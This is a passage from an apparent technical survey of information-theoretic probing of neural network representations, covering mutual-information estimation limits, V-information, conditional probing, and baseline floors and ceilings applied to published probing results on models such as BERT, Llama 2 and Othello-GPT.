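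Contrastive estimators give a model one item and k candidates, and the model has to pick the candidate that belongs with the item. Even if the model is right every time, it has only distinguished among k possibilities, so the estimate can't exceed log₂ k bits. With 128 candidates, the maximum is 7 bits. McAllester and Stratos tested such an estimator on two artificial variables that shared about 153 bits of information, and the estimate was 7 bits.

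They also proved a limit for every possible method. Suppose a method takes N samples and returns a lower bound on mutual information that is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. Then for N of at least 50, the bound will almost always be at most

2 ln N + 5

in natural-log units, each of which is about 1.44 bits. For a million samples, this comes to about 47 bits.

The proof uses the fact that mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable (continuous variables reduce to this case if we divide their values into bins). If we draw N items from a vast collection of rare items, almost none will appear twice. The same is true of a collection with only some fixed multiple of N² items, so we can't tell from the sample which collection it came from. A method that is valid for every distribution therefore has to allow for the smaller collection, whose entropy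 is at most about 2 ln N plus a constant.

This limit is not a problem for part-of-speech probing, because sixteen tags have an entropy of at most 4 bits. It matters when measuring larger amounts of information, such as how much a representation carries about an entire document.

To estimate large amounts of mutual information, McAllester and Stratos recommend training a separate model to minimise cross-entropy for each of two entropies, then subtracting one estimate from the other. On the variables that shared 153 bits, this method gave about 150 bits. In general, the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because both entropy estimates may be too high. A probe's estimate, H(Y) − CE, has the same form, but it is close to a true lower bound because the entropy of a small set of tags is easy to measure accurately. The gain subtracts one probe's cross-entropy from another's, so it is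 not guaranteed to be even close to a lower bound.

### A fact about language, or the wrong target?

With perfect probes, the gain over word identity would be I(Y; S | W), where W is the word. This is the information the rest of the sentence adds about the word's part of speech, and it would be the same for every network that satisfies the injectivity assumption. Pimentel and colleagues therefore concluded that a perfect probe "provides insights about language and not about the actual representations". They urged researchers to instead study how easily a reader can extract information, but did not offer a way to measure this.

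The argument equally supports the conclusion that mutual information is the wrong target, and this is the better conclusion. Researchers want to know what training has changed, or what one layer makes available that another doesn't. On the puzzles about houses, for example, Zhang and colleagues' probes did clearly better on a trained Qwen model than on a copy with random weights. If both networks are injective, mutual information is the same for both, so it can't be used to measure that difference.

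The published estimates also don't behave like mutual information. FastText and one-hot vectors carry the same information about a word's tag, yet their estimates differ by 0.25 bits in English. The estimates measure how well the best of 50 MLPs could predict the tag after training on a particular dataset, which is closer to V-information, the information available to a restricted family of models. This also undermines the argument for using the most complex probe, which was meant to get closer to the true mutual information. For an injective network, that quantity depends only on the text, not on the network.

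Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, largely accepted this criticism of the earlier work. They traced the strange result to mutual information's assumption that the reader already knows the true probabilities. Their alternative, Bayesian mutual information, measures how much a representation improves the predictions of a reader who has seen only a given number of labelled examples. The data-processing inequality doesn't apply to such a reader, so a network can make a sentence more informative. A representation can also make predictions worse. With very few examples of English grammatical relations, the probe overfit to BERT's vectors and predicted worse than it would have from the overall label frequencies alone.

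Nikolaou and colleagues draw a more optimistic lesson from injectivity. If a probe fails, they write, "it is not because the information is missing", and they consider this a sound foundation for probing. Injectivity does count against Adi and colleagues' assumption that a property is absent if no classifier can find it. But it also makes a probe's success less informative. If the last vector contains the whole prompt, a sufficiently powerful probe could work out anything that the prompt determines, whether or not the network had computed any of it. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adopts a more practical standard and calls a model invertible only if someone can find a function that inverts it.

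Unrestricted readers cause the same trouble in another area of interpretability, *causal abstraction*. This method tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm by changing parts of the network's representations and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, assuming injectivity and a few other conditions, almost any network matches any algorithm if the map between them can be any function. In one of their experiments, language models with random weights perfectly matched an algorithm for a language task that the models can't do.

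Mutual information remains useful where a representation has actually lost information. Adi and colleagues' averaged word vectors are the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", so no probe can determine from the average alone who was bitten. Similarly, no probe can determine from a causal model's vector for the first word of a sentence which words follow. Both losses can be inferred from how the representation is computed, but a failed probe could not have established them.

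## How much information can a limited reader use?

An encrypted message is as informative as the original when measured by mutual information, because a reader with unlimited computation could decrypt it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure for limited readers called predictive V-information, where V is the set of functions the reader may use to make predictions.

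### The definition

Each function f in V takes an input x and assigns a probability to every possible label. It must also make a prediction, written f[∅], when there is no input. In a probing experiment, x is a representation and V is the probe family, such as all functions of the form softmax(Wx + b).

The *V-entropy* is the lowest average loss that any function in V can achieve without the input. The *conditional V-entropy* is the lowest average loss with the input. Writing E for the average over the true distribution of inputs and labels,

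H_V(Y) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

V-information is the difference between them:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

(Sometimes functions in V can approach the lowest loss without reaching it. The minimum then means the value they approach.)

Xu and colleagues also require that the reader be able to ignore the input. If some function in V ever predicts a 70% chance of "noun", V must also contain a function that predicts 70% whatever the input is, and when there is no input. Linear probes meet this condition, because setting W to zero leaves softmax(b), which is the same for every representation. The condition guarantees that V-information is never negative, because the best prediction the reader can make without the input is still available when it has the input.

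A linear or MLP probe can match any label frequencies by adjusting its final biases, so for these families H_V(Y) equals the entropy H(Y). V-information is therefore H(Y) minus the lowest cross-entropy that a probe in the family can reach. Pimentel and colleagues used the same formula as a lower bound on mutual information, so they treated any shortfall of the probe as an error in the estimate. For V-information, a shortfall caused by the limits of the family is part of what the experimenter wants to measure.

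Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that an ordinary probing experiment already estimates V-information if it reports held-out cross-entropy. English part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the best MLP probe on multilingual BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so the estimate for that family of MLPs is 3.38 bits. The estimate tends to be slightly low, because a trained probe is rarely the best function in its family.

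### Two special cases

If V contains every function, it contains the one that returns the true probabilities p(y | x). That function's KL divergence from the true distribution is zero, so its cross-entropy equals the ordinary conditional entropy, and V-information equals mutual information.

For numerical labels, Xu and colleagues consider a reader who predicts a Gaussian (a bell curve) with a fixed variance of ½, centred on a linear function of the input. In natural-log units (nats), the loss on each example is the squared error plus a constant. Without the input, the best centre is the mean of Y, and the average squared error is the variance of Y. The constants cancel, which leaves

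I_V(X → Y) = Var(Y) − lowest mean squared error = R² × Var(Y)

where R² is the share of the variance that a linear regression explains.

This "unnormalised R²" depends on the units of Y. Suppose X explains half the variance in people's heights, which have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The V-information is 50 nats with heights in centimetres and 0.005 nats with heights in metres. If X and Y are jointly Gaussian, the mutual information is 0.35 nats either way. V-information can therefore exceed mutual information here, although it can't for linear or MLP classification probes. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026), which measures how much text helps to forecast a series of numbers, reports R² itself. R² doesn't depend on units, but it is a fraction rather than an amount of information in nats or bits.

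### The exclusive-or

Suppose a representation consists of two independent fair bits, and the label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Neither bit alone carries any information about the label, because the other bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Together the two bits determine the label, so the mutual information between the representation and the label is 1 bit. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) uses this as the standard example of "synergistic" information.

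A linear probe computes a score s = w₁A + w₂B + c and gives label 1 a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). The table shows a probe with s = 2A + 2B − 1.

| A | B | Label | Score | Predicted label | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4.40 |

One linear probe for XOR gets three of the four cases right. No linear threshold can do better, because the cases are the corners of a square and opposite corners have the same label. But the probe's average loss is 1.44 bits, higher than the 1 bit of a probe that always predicts 50%.

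Other weights can't bring the loss below 1 bit either. If the margin t is s when the label is 1 and −s when it is 0, the loss is log₂(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The four margins are −c, w₂ + c, w₁ + c and −(w₁ + w₂ + c), which add up to zero whatever the weights are, so their average is zero. Because the loss is convex in t, the average loss is at least the loss at the average margin, which is log₂(1 + e⁰) = 1 bit. Setting all the weights to zero gives a loss of exactly 1 bit. The conditional V-entropy is therefore 1 bit, the same as the entropy of the label, so the linear V-information is 0 bits.

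A reader in this family can be 75% accurate and still have no usable information, because the family ties confidence to distance from the boundary, and the probe is therefore most confident in the case it gets wrong. A different reader could draw one line and then pick a separate probability for each side. If the line cuts off the corner where both bits are 0, the label there is certain, and two of the three corners on the other side have label 1. The remaining uncertainty averages ¾ × 0.918 = 0.69 bits, so this reader has 0.31 bits of V-information. Both readers are linear, so an experimenter has to specify the family more precisely than "linear".

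Adding the product AB to the representation as a third number raises the linear V-information to 1 bit. The expression A + B − 2AB equals the label in all four cases, so a linear probe can turn it into a score of +k for label 1 and −k for label 0. The loss is then log₂(1 + e⁻ᵏ), which is about 0.01 bits at k = 5 and approaches zero as k grows.

### How computation creates usable information

A and B already determine their product, so adding it leaves the mutual information at 1 bit. Linear V-information rises from 0 to 1 bit because the reader no longer has to multiply A and B. V-information therefore does not obey the data-processing inequality, which Xu and colleagues consider an advantage.

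Suppose someone encrypts a restaurant review with RSA, a standard method that uses a public key. Anyone with the public key and unlimited time could recover the review, so the encrypted text has the same mutual information with the reviewer's opinion as the original. For a reader limited to ordinary language-processing models, the encrypted text has almost no V-information about the opinion, and decrypting it creates V-information.

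Processing can increase V-information only when it does something the reader could not have done alone. If applying a transformation t and then any member of V is always equivalent to applying some member of V, then t can't increase V-information. A linear probe can absorb any linear map into its own weights, so a linear layer never increases linear V-information, but a nonlinear layer can. This is why the accuracy of Alain and Bengio's linear probes could rise with depth.

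*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to training data. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned to play at a superhuman level from the rules alone. By the usual measures it learned almost nothing, because a reader with unlimited computation could work out good moves from the rules. Finzi and colleagues think this is a flaw in those measures. They also discuss pseudorandom generators, which expand a short secret seed into a long sequence. With unlimited time, a reader could try every seed and predict the rest of the sequence, but cryptographers believe that no practical algorithm can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing.

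Unlike mutual information, V-information also depends on the direction of prediction. With the exclusive-or, a linear probe gets 0 bits about the label from A and B. In the other direction, a linear probe with four classes gets 1 bit about the pair (A, B) from the label, because each label leaves two equally likely pairs, which reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1. Xu and colleagues connect this asymmetry to one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For example, multiplying two large primes is much easier than factoring their product.

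### The best reader and the actual one

V-information reflects what the best function in a family can do, and a system may not use that function. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems whose inputs each carry 1 bit of V-information for the same family. One system always chooses the right label, and the other is wrong half the time.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) found a milder version in Pythia, a set of open language models with saved copies from throughout their training. The last step of these models is a matrix that turns each representation into scores for the possible next tokens. Replacing the one-billion-parameter model's matrix at training step 256 with its matrix from step 1,000 lowered the next-token loss by 1.50 nats. At step 512, the same replacement lowered the loss by only 0.15 nats. The replacement didn't change the representations, so early in training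 they contained linearly usable information that the model's own matrix did not extract.

### How accurate is an estimate?

Xu and colleagues proved a limit on the error when an experimenter fits the best function in V to N examples and computes V-information from those same examples. If every log-probability lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

error ≤ 4𝓡 + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

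Here 𝓡 is the Rademacher complexity of the family's losses. It measures how closely the losses of a function in V can match random signs, with +1 or −1 assigned to each example by a coin toss. A closer match means higher complexity and less reliable estimates. For typical restricted families, 𝓡 shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If V contains all functions, 𝓡 may not shrink at all, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for mutual information.

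For linear Gaussian predictors with a variance of 1, Xu and colleagues give an explicit formula. If the inputs, labels and weights all have norms (lengths) of at most 1, it becomes

error ≤ (4 + ln 2π) / (2√N) × (1 + 4√(2 ln(1/δ)))

With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.0292 × 10.79, or about 0.31 nats, and holds with 90% probability. The proof seems to give a 4 instead of the 1 in the last bracket, which would raise the bound to about 0.40 nats.

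Either figure is large for this problem. The V-information here is at most half the variance of Y, and labels with a norm of at most 1 have a variance of at most 1, so it cannot exceed 0.5 nats. An estimate of 0.2 nats from 10,000 examples would not rule out a true value of zero. The published formula requires about ten million examples to reduce the bound to 0.01 nats. The theorem shows that estimates for a restricted family converge at a known rate, but it helps little in judging a typical experiment.

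The actual error is usually much smaller than the bound, because the bound has to hold for every distribution and every function in the family. Testing on held-out data is a more practical check. If the losses on 10,000 new examples have a standard deviation of 1 bit, their average has a standard error of 0.01 bits. This estimate is precise, but it applies only to the probe that was trained, and the same family may contain a better one.

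Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, show how training can distort the estimate. They trained four language models on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. After ten passes through the data, the V-information estimates on test data were at their lowest, although accuracy had fallen only slightly. The models had overfitted, which raised their losses well before many of their answers became wrong. The true V-information had not changed, since it depends only on the family and the data distribution.

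### Information in a single example

Ethayarajh and colleagues also defined V-information for individual examples. Let g be the best function in V without the input and g′ the best one with it. The *pointwise V-information* of an input x with label y is

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

Pointwise V-information (PVI) is how much the input raises the log-probability of the correct label. Its average over the distribution is the V-information. If two labels are equally common and g′, the model that sees the input, gives the correct one a probability of 0.9, the PVI is 0.85 bits; at a probability of 0.1, it is −2.32 bits. Individual values can be negative even though the average over the whole distribution can't be.

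Very low PVI values can reveal wrong labels. In CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, "Cynthia chewed." is labelled ungrammatical and had a PVI of −3.51 bits for BERT. Ethayarajh and colleagues thought the label was probably a mistake. They also found that predictions tended to be wrong when PVI fell below about 0.5 bits on all three of their main datasets. This threshold partly follows from how PVI is calculated. With three equally common labels, a prediction must be correct if the model gives the correct label a probability above one half, which corresponds to a PVI above 0.58 bits.

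Averaging PVI over part of the data can show what a model is relying on. BERT's average PVI on SNLI was between 1.06 and 1.31 bits, depending on the label. When BERT was trained and tested on only the second sentence of each pair, the average was still 0.55 to 0.59 bits. The relationship between two sentences should not be so predictable from one of them, so the crowdworkers who wrote the second sentences had probably left clues in their wording. Shuffling the words lowered BERT's average by less than 0.1 bits, which suggests that word order hardly mattered.

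In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) turned such comparisons into standard tests for datasets. They applied them to the human preference data used to train chatbots and found that the difference in length between two responses often helped predict which one people preferred. The same approach could help with probing, where a shortcut in the labels can make a representation look more informative than it is.

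### Comparing two representations

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, argue that whether two networks, or two layers, represent their inputs in the same way depends on the reader. To measure similarity, they predict one representation from the other using a function in V, calculate R², repeat this in the opposite direction, and take the lower score. With Gaussian predictions, R² is the usable information divided by the variance, as in the linear regression case.

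Across 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image classifiers, similarity was lowest when the family V allowed only approximate rotations, higher when it also allowed rescaling, and highest when it allowed any linear map plus a constant. A larger family can't fit worse if training finds its best function, so this result mainly confirms that the training worked. The choice of V still matters in practice, because two layers can appear different when the reader is restricted and nearly identical when it is more flexible.

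Two popular similarity measures, CKA and RSA, closely tracked the score for rotations with rescaling (R² of 0.937 and 0.912), while a third, SVCCA, tracked it less well (0.650). The definitions of these measures don't include a reader, but researchers who use CKA or RSA may still be choosing a family of readers without realising it. This evidence comes from simple fully connected networks, and none of the experiments included transformers.

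### Does the choice of family make the answer arbitrary?

For the exclusive-or, the usable information was 0, 0.31 or 1 bit, depending on the reader. This dependence can also matter for privacy. Some researchers train representations to hide a sensitive attribute, such as gender, so that a particular kind of neural network can't predict it. On three standard datasets, Xu and colleagues found that other kinds of network could usually recover more about the attribute. Zero V-information for one family of networks therefore doesn't guarantee privacy against another.

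Hewitt and colleagues reply that V is a hypothesis about how a representation encodes a property, and that an advantage of the measure is that it makes this hypothesis explicit. With a linear family, the hypothesis is that weighted sums can recover the property. If V-information is low, the experimenter can reject that hypothesis without concluding that the property is absent. For the recurrent networks that stored symbols by size, the right V was a family of probes that identify and subtract one symbol at a time.

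This is a good reply as long as the experimenter has a reason for choosing V and chooses it before seeing the results. Hewitt and colleagues say that the reason has to come from outside the theory. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) suggest one in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*: a probe used to find out what a part of a network could extract should have the same form as that part.

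They applied this to attention heads, which compute a weight for every pair of words in a sentence. Their probe had the same form as an attention head, but its matrices were newly trained, and it used the weights to assign a probability to each possible grammatical tree. They estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its tree on average. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, and up to 27.7 and 25.5 bits from the related models ALBERT and RoBERTa, but much less from an untrained network. A more restricted probe, which had to use the same matrix for both words in a pair, extracted at most 23 bits.

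An attention head could therefore recover most of the grammatical structure from these representations. The 90% figure for BERT is less certain, because the 31.2-bit total came from the best deep network trained in the study, and the true total may be higher. However, BERT's own attention heads did not produce weights that closely resembled grammatical trees.

### Changes in the data

V-information also depends on which inputs occur. In the exclusive-or example, suppose that A and B are never both 1 and that the other three cases are equally common. The label then equals A + B, which a linear probe can read perfectly. Linear V-information rises from 0 to 0.92 bits, although the representation, the probe family and the rule for the labels are unchanged.

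Mutual information also depends on the data distribution, but here it falls only from 1 bit to 0.92, while linear V-information rises from zero to its maximum. An experimenter whose data lacked the fourth case would conclude that the property is linearly readable, which would be false once that case appeared. A V-information estimate therefore needs a description of both the data and the family.

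### The number of examples

The definition of V-information doesn't account for how many examples the reader needs. It compares the best functions in V, even if finding them would take millions of labeled examples. Pimentel and Cotterell object to this. They proved that under certain conditions their Bayesian measure approaches V-information as the number of examples grows without limit, so V-information describes what a reader could eventually use.

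Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, give an example that extends the exclusive-or to many bits. The label is 1 if an odd number of bits in some hidden subset are 1. One representation contains all the raw bits, and the other contains only a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong. Suppose there are 100 raw bits, the copy is right 90% of the time, and V includes the rule for every possible subset. The raw bits then have 1 bit of V-information and the noisy copy has 0.53 bits, so V-information ranks the raw bits higher however many labelled examples are available. But someone with only 20 examples can't identify the hidden subset and would do far better with the noisy copy. A few more than 100 examples are almost always enough to identify the subset exactly, which makes the raw bits the better choice.

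## How much does a representation add to a simple baseline?

V-information counts everything a probe can extract from a representation, including what the same probe could extract from a much simpler baseline. For English, MLP probes extracted about 3.38 bits about part-of-speech tags from multilingual BERT and 3.22 bits from fastText vectors, which only identify the word. The usual remedy is to subtract the baseline's score from the representation's. Hewitt and colleagues call this *baselined probing* and note that it misleads when the representation and the baseline carry information about different parts of the property.

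### What subtraction gets wrong

A hypothetical language has four word classes, each with a singular and a plural tag, and every word is spelled the same way in both. If the eight tags are equally common, a tag has 3 bits of entropy. The word alone identifies its class, which provides 2 of those bits. A network infers from context whether each word is singular or plural, and one layer's representation contains only this. A probe on that layer extracts 1 bit, so its baselined score is 1 − 2 = −1 bit. The layer scores below the word alone, even though it provides the 1 bit that the word lacks.

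Real layers are less extreme, but a later layer can still lose detail about individual words while gaining information from context. Subtraction measures only the net change, so a layer that adds a lot and discards as much gets the same score as one that does neither.

*Conditional probing* avoids this by giving the baseline to both probes. Write B for the baseline vector and R for the representation. One probe reads [B; R], the two vectors joined end to end, and the other reads [B; 0], with zeros in place of R. (Any other constant would do.) With cross-entropy as the measure of performance, the difference between the probes estimates the *conditional V-information*:

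I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

In the invented language, the first probe gets all 3 bits and the second gets 2, so the layer adds 1 bit.

Like ordinary V-information, the difference can't be negative if each probe is the best in its family. It also can't be smaller than the baselined score, because the probe that reads both vectors could ignore B. The two measures differ by the amount B would add to a probe that already reads R.

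Hewitt and colleagues note that the "gain" Pimentel and colleagues estimated for BERT is conditional in theory but baselined in practice, since it comes from one probe on BERT and a separate probe on fastText. The BERT probe therefore had to learn to identify each word from its BERT vector before it could match the fastText probe, which may be why six of the eleven gains for part-of-speech tags were negative. A probe that read both vectors would not have needed to learn this, although it could still have overfitted.

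Conditional probing still depends on the probe family. In the exclusive-or example, suppose B holds one bit and R the other. Together they determine the label, but the conditional linear V-information of R given B is zero.

### Part of speech in RoBERTa

Hewitt and Liang had left open whether layers differ in how well they represent parts of speech or only in how easily a probe can identify words in them. To find out, Hewitt and colleagues trained linear probes on RoBERTa, a transformer. Its embedding layer gives each word a vector that does not depend on context, and twelve contextual layers follow. They used the embedding layer as the baseline and probed for five properties: coarse and fine part-of-speech tags, grammatical relations, named entities and sentiment.

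Conditional probing showed that information about parts of speech that wasn't available from the embedding lasted much deeper into the network, and only the information already in the embedding faded. The late layers mostly lose the identity of the word. Baselined probing, which subtracts the baseline's performance, suggested that part-of-speech information in general fades in the later layers, and an experimenter who relied on it would have concluded that those layers lose what context reveals about a word's grammar. ELMo showed a similar pattern.

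The correction had less effect on the other properties. It reduced the differences between layers for grammatical relations and left the trends unchanged for named entities and sentiment. It probably matters most for part of speech because the word alone determines so much of the answer.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

A representation may add little because it is poor or because there was little left to add. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The *floor* is how well a declared set of simple inputs, O, predicts the property. The *ceiling* is how well the full input, X, predicts it. For a numerical property Y, both are shares of variance explained:

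floor = 1 − E[Var(Y | O)] / Var(Y)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(Y | X)] / Var(Y)

The *headroom* is the ceiling minus the floor, and the probe's normalised score is the share of the headroom it recovers:

share recovered = (probe's R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe can score below the floor, which makes the share negative. It can't score above the true ceiling, because the network computes the representation from the input. In a second version of the formula, the probe takes both the simple inputs and the representation, so the numerator is the conditional probing gain, measured in R² instead of bits. With ideal probes, this version is never lower than the first, because it doesn't penalise the representation for discarding information that the simple inputs contain.

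Garg tested the method on small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, which combines several studies of the same effect. Each study i reports an estimate and a sampling variance σᵢ², which reflects the limits of its sample. The true effect also varies between studies, with a variance τ² that the network never receives. The ideal weight for a study is

wᵢ = 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²)

so the network has to infer τ² from how widely the estimates scatter. The probes predicted the logarithm of the sum of these weights, a measure of how precisely the studies together pin down the effect. The simple inputs were the sampling variances, and the full input added the studies' estimates.

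Garg then changed the data so that sampling variance typically made up 71% of a study's total variance instead of 31%. The table shows results for the largest network, all with linear predictors. The figures are averages over five training runs, so some differ slightly from values calculated from the rounded numbers.

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.63 | 0.41 |
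| Headroom | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Probe on the representation alone | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Conditional gain | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Conditional gain as a share of headroom | 0.95 | 0.95 |

On the shifted data, the conditional gain and the headroom both fell by almost half, and the share recovered stayed at 0.95. The gain fell because these data contained less to recover, though the drop alone would suggest that the representation had become much less informative.

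Headroom can shrink because the property stops depending on the hidden quantity. The floor then rises, since the simple inputs predict the property almost as well as the full input does. Headroom can also shrink because the hidden quantity can no longer be inferred from the input, which lowers the ceiling. Garg had expected both in this experiment, because large sampling variances make τ² matter less to the weights and also make it harder to infer. The data came from a known formula, so Garg could calculate the true floor and ceiling. The floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so most of the lost headroom came from τ² being harder to infer.

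The figure of 0.95 means that the probe did nearly as well as a linear predictor given hand-built summaries of the studies. Against the true ceilings, the best probe on the representation recovered 78% of the headroom before the shift and 82% after it. The share still did not fall, but in both cases the probes could not recover about a fifth of the available information.

A constant share also doesn't mean that the network's predictions stayed accurate. Their error rose twelvefold, going from 1.03 to 2.08 times the error of an estimator that is given τ². The network has no access to τ², so some of this deterioration was unavoidable, but the probe results don't show how much.

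Headroom can also differ between datasets that an experimenter would otherwise compare directly. Garg probed scGPT, a model trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends partly on how much a gene's activity varies from cell to cell. The probe scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another, but the depth of the measurements alone gave 0.60 on the first and only 0.13 on the second. The probe recovered 57% of the headroom on the first dataset and 52% on the second, so scGPT did about equally well on both.

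### Four published claims

Garg also calculated floors for four well-known sets of probing results. Each floor is the best score that a linear model, an MLP or a set of decision trees achieved from simple features of the input, such as counts of short letter sequences. None of these predictors used the language model.

The table gives R² for places and accuracy for everything else. Where there are two probe scores, the first is for a smaller version of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters for places, 13 billion for truth) and the second is for the 70-billion-parameter version.

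| Property | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
| Coordinates of US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 63% / 75% |
| Coordinates of New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −17% / 4% |
| Othello: black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello: black, white or empty (nonlinear probe) | 0.80 | 0.89 | 45% |
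| Othello: mine, yours or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Truth: from number comparisons to translations | 0.49 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 94% |
| Truth: from cities to negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 / 0.99 | 92% / 98% |
| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 11% |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 27% |
| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −24% |
| User's socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 14% |

**Places.** Gurnee and Tegmark reported that linear probes could predict the coordinates of a named place from Llama 2. Spelling alone also predicts them surprisingly well, partly because some names include a larger place, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". The probes still did far better than spelling for the world and the United States, so the claim holds at those scales. It does not hold for New York City, where names often contain a borough or a number. The 95% confidence interval for the spelling baseline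 there runs from 0.29 to 0.37. The larger model's score falls inside that interval, and the smaller model's falls below it. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models might form a map of the city, but they might equally be better at picking up clues in the names.

**The Othello board.** The simple features record who placed a disc on each square and when, but not which discs were later flipped. The linear probe for black and white discs was less accurate than this baseline. To check that the comparison was fair, Garg also gave a linear probe the placement features and the representation together. Adding the representation changed accuracy by −0.001 when the labels were black and white, but raised it by 0.18 when they were "mine" and "yours". So the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board still holds, but the claim that it does so linearly depends on the relative labels that Nanda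 and colleagues introduced.

Marks and Tegmark reported that true and false statements differ along a direction in the representation, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement works on others. In most of their datasets, the wording of a statement doesn't reveal whether it is true. The exceptions are two sets of number comparisons, where wording alone predicts truth with 97% and 99% accuracy, so a probe's high score within either set shows little about what the representation adds. Transfer to other kinds of statement is better evidence. On statements about Spanish translations, a text classifier trained on the number comparisons was at chance, while probes trained on the same comparisons scored 97%.

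Some transfers failed. Probes trained only on "larger than" statements scored 7% and 55% on "smaller than" statements, and the text classifier scored 0%, because every clue it had learned now predicted the wrong answer. Garg doesn't calculate a share of headroom when the floor is well below chance. Both successful transfers in the table started from paired datasets, such as statements about cities together with their negations. The claim holds for those transfers, but beating a text-only floor rules out wording as the explanation but not other properties that can go with truth, such as instruction-following.

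**User attributes.** Chen and colleagues reported that linear probes on Llama-2-Chat could predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and took this as evidence that the model forms an internal representation of its user. The baseline accuracies are so high that no probe could have shown much. Language models wrote the conversations while playing users with the given attributes, and the text contains many clues to those attributes. A classifier given only the user's messages did about as well as one given the whole conversation. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so some of the clues were specific to the writing style of the model playing the user.

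These scores do not show whether Llama-2-Chat represents its users. A proper test needs conversations where the wording makes the attribute less obvious. The percentages in the last column mean almost nothing here, because the headroom is only 2 to 8 points and a one-point difference changes the share a great deal.

### How much depends on the reference points?

For Othello, the ceiling is 1 because the moves determine the board. Garg couldn't estimate a ceiling for the other claims and set it to 1, which makes positive shares too low. For example, if the best possible prediction from a place's name had an R² of 0.95, the 70-billion-parameter model's share for world places would be 88% instead of 77%. Weak floors make the shares too high, since a better text-only predictor would raise the floor and lower the share. The percentages could therefore be too high or too low.

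The text-only floors also don't quite fit the formal definition. Counts of letter sequences usually identify a name, so they contain nearly all the information in the input. A reader who already knew geography could convert the counts into coordinates, and the formula would then put the floor as high as the ceiling. Garg measured how much certain predictors could learn about geography from the names in the training set. A larger training set would probably raise the floor, even with no change to Llama 2. As with mutual information, the solution is to specify the reader, including the examples it learns from.

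The choice of simple inputs can decide the verdict. For the linear black-and-white Othello probe, Garg tried three sets of features, each including the one before:

| What the floor's features include | Floor | Share recovered by the linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Move number and the square's position | 0.62 | 33% |
| Also whether a player used the square recently | 0.66 | 24% |
| Also who first placed a disc there, and when | 0.80 | −30% |

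With the first set of simple inputs, an experimenter could report that the probe recovers a third of the available information, but with the third set, the same probe does worse than a record of where the discs were placed. For the "mine" and "yours" labels, the share stays between 92% and 96% whichever set is used. Garg recommends choosing the simple inputs before looking at any probe scores, and reporting a series like this one when no single choice is obviously right.

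A baseline estimate can also be too noisy to subtract. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tried to detect whether a language model had seen a benchmark's questions during training. A probe learns to separate the suspect questions from ones the model can't have seen, but it will use any difference between the two sets, including topic and style. Braun therefore subtracted a baseline for surface differences. This correction was clearly needed on real models, but in one comparison of older and newer texts, the baseline accuracy varied by up to 29.1 points between layers.

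But the estimated baseline changed substantially when Braun split the data differently. Its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the chance results used to judge significance. The only result that had looked significant had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once Braun included the uncertainty in the baseline. Conditional gains and shares of headroom can have the same problem, so a baseline needs its own error bars, as Garg's floors have.

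### Tools that describe activations in words

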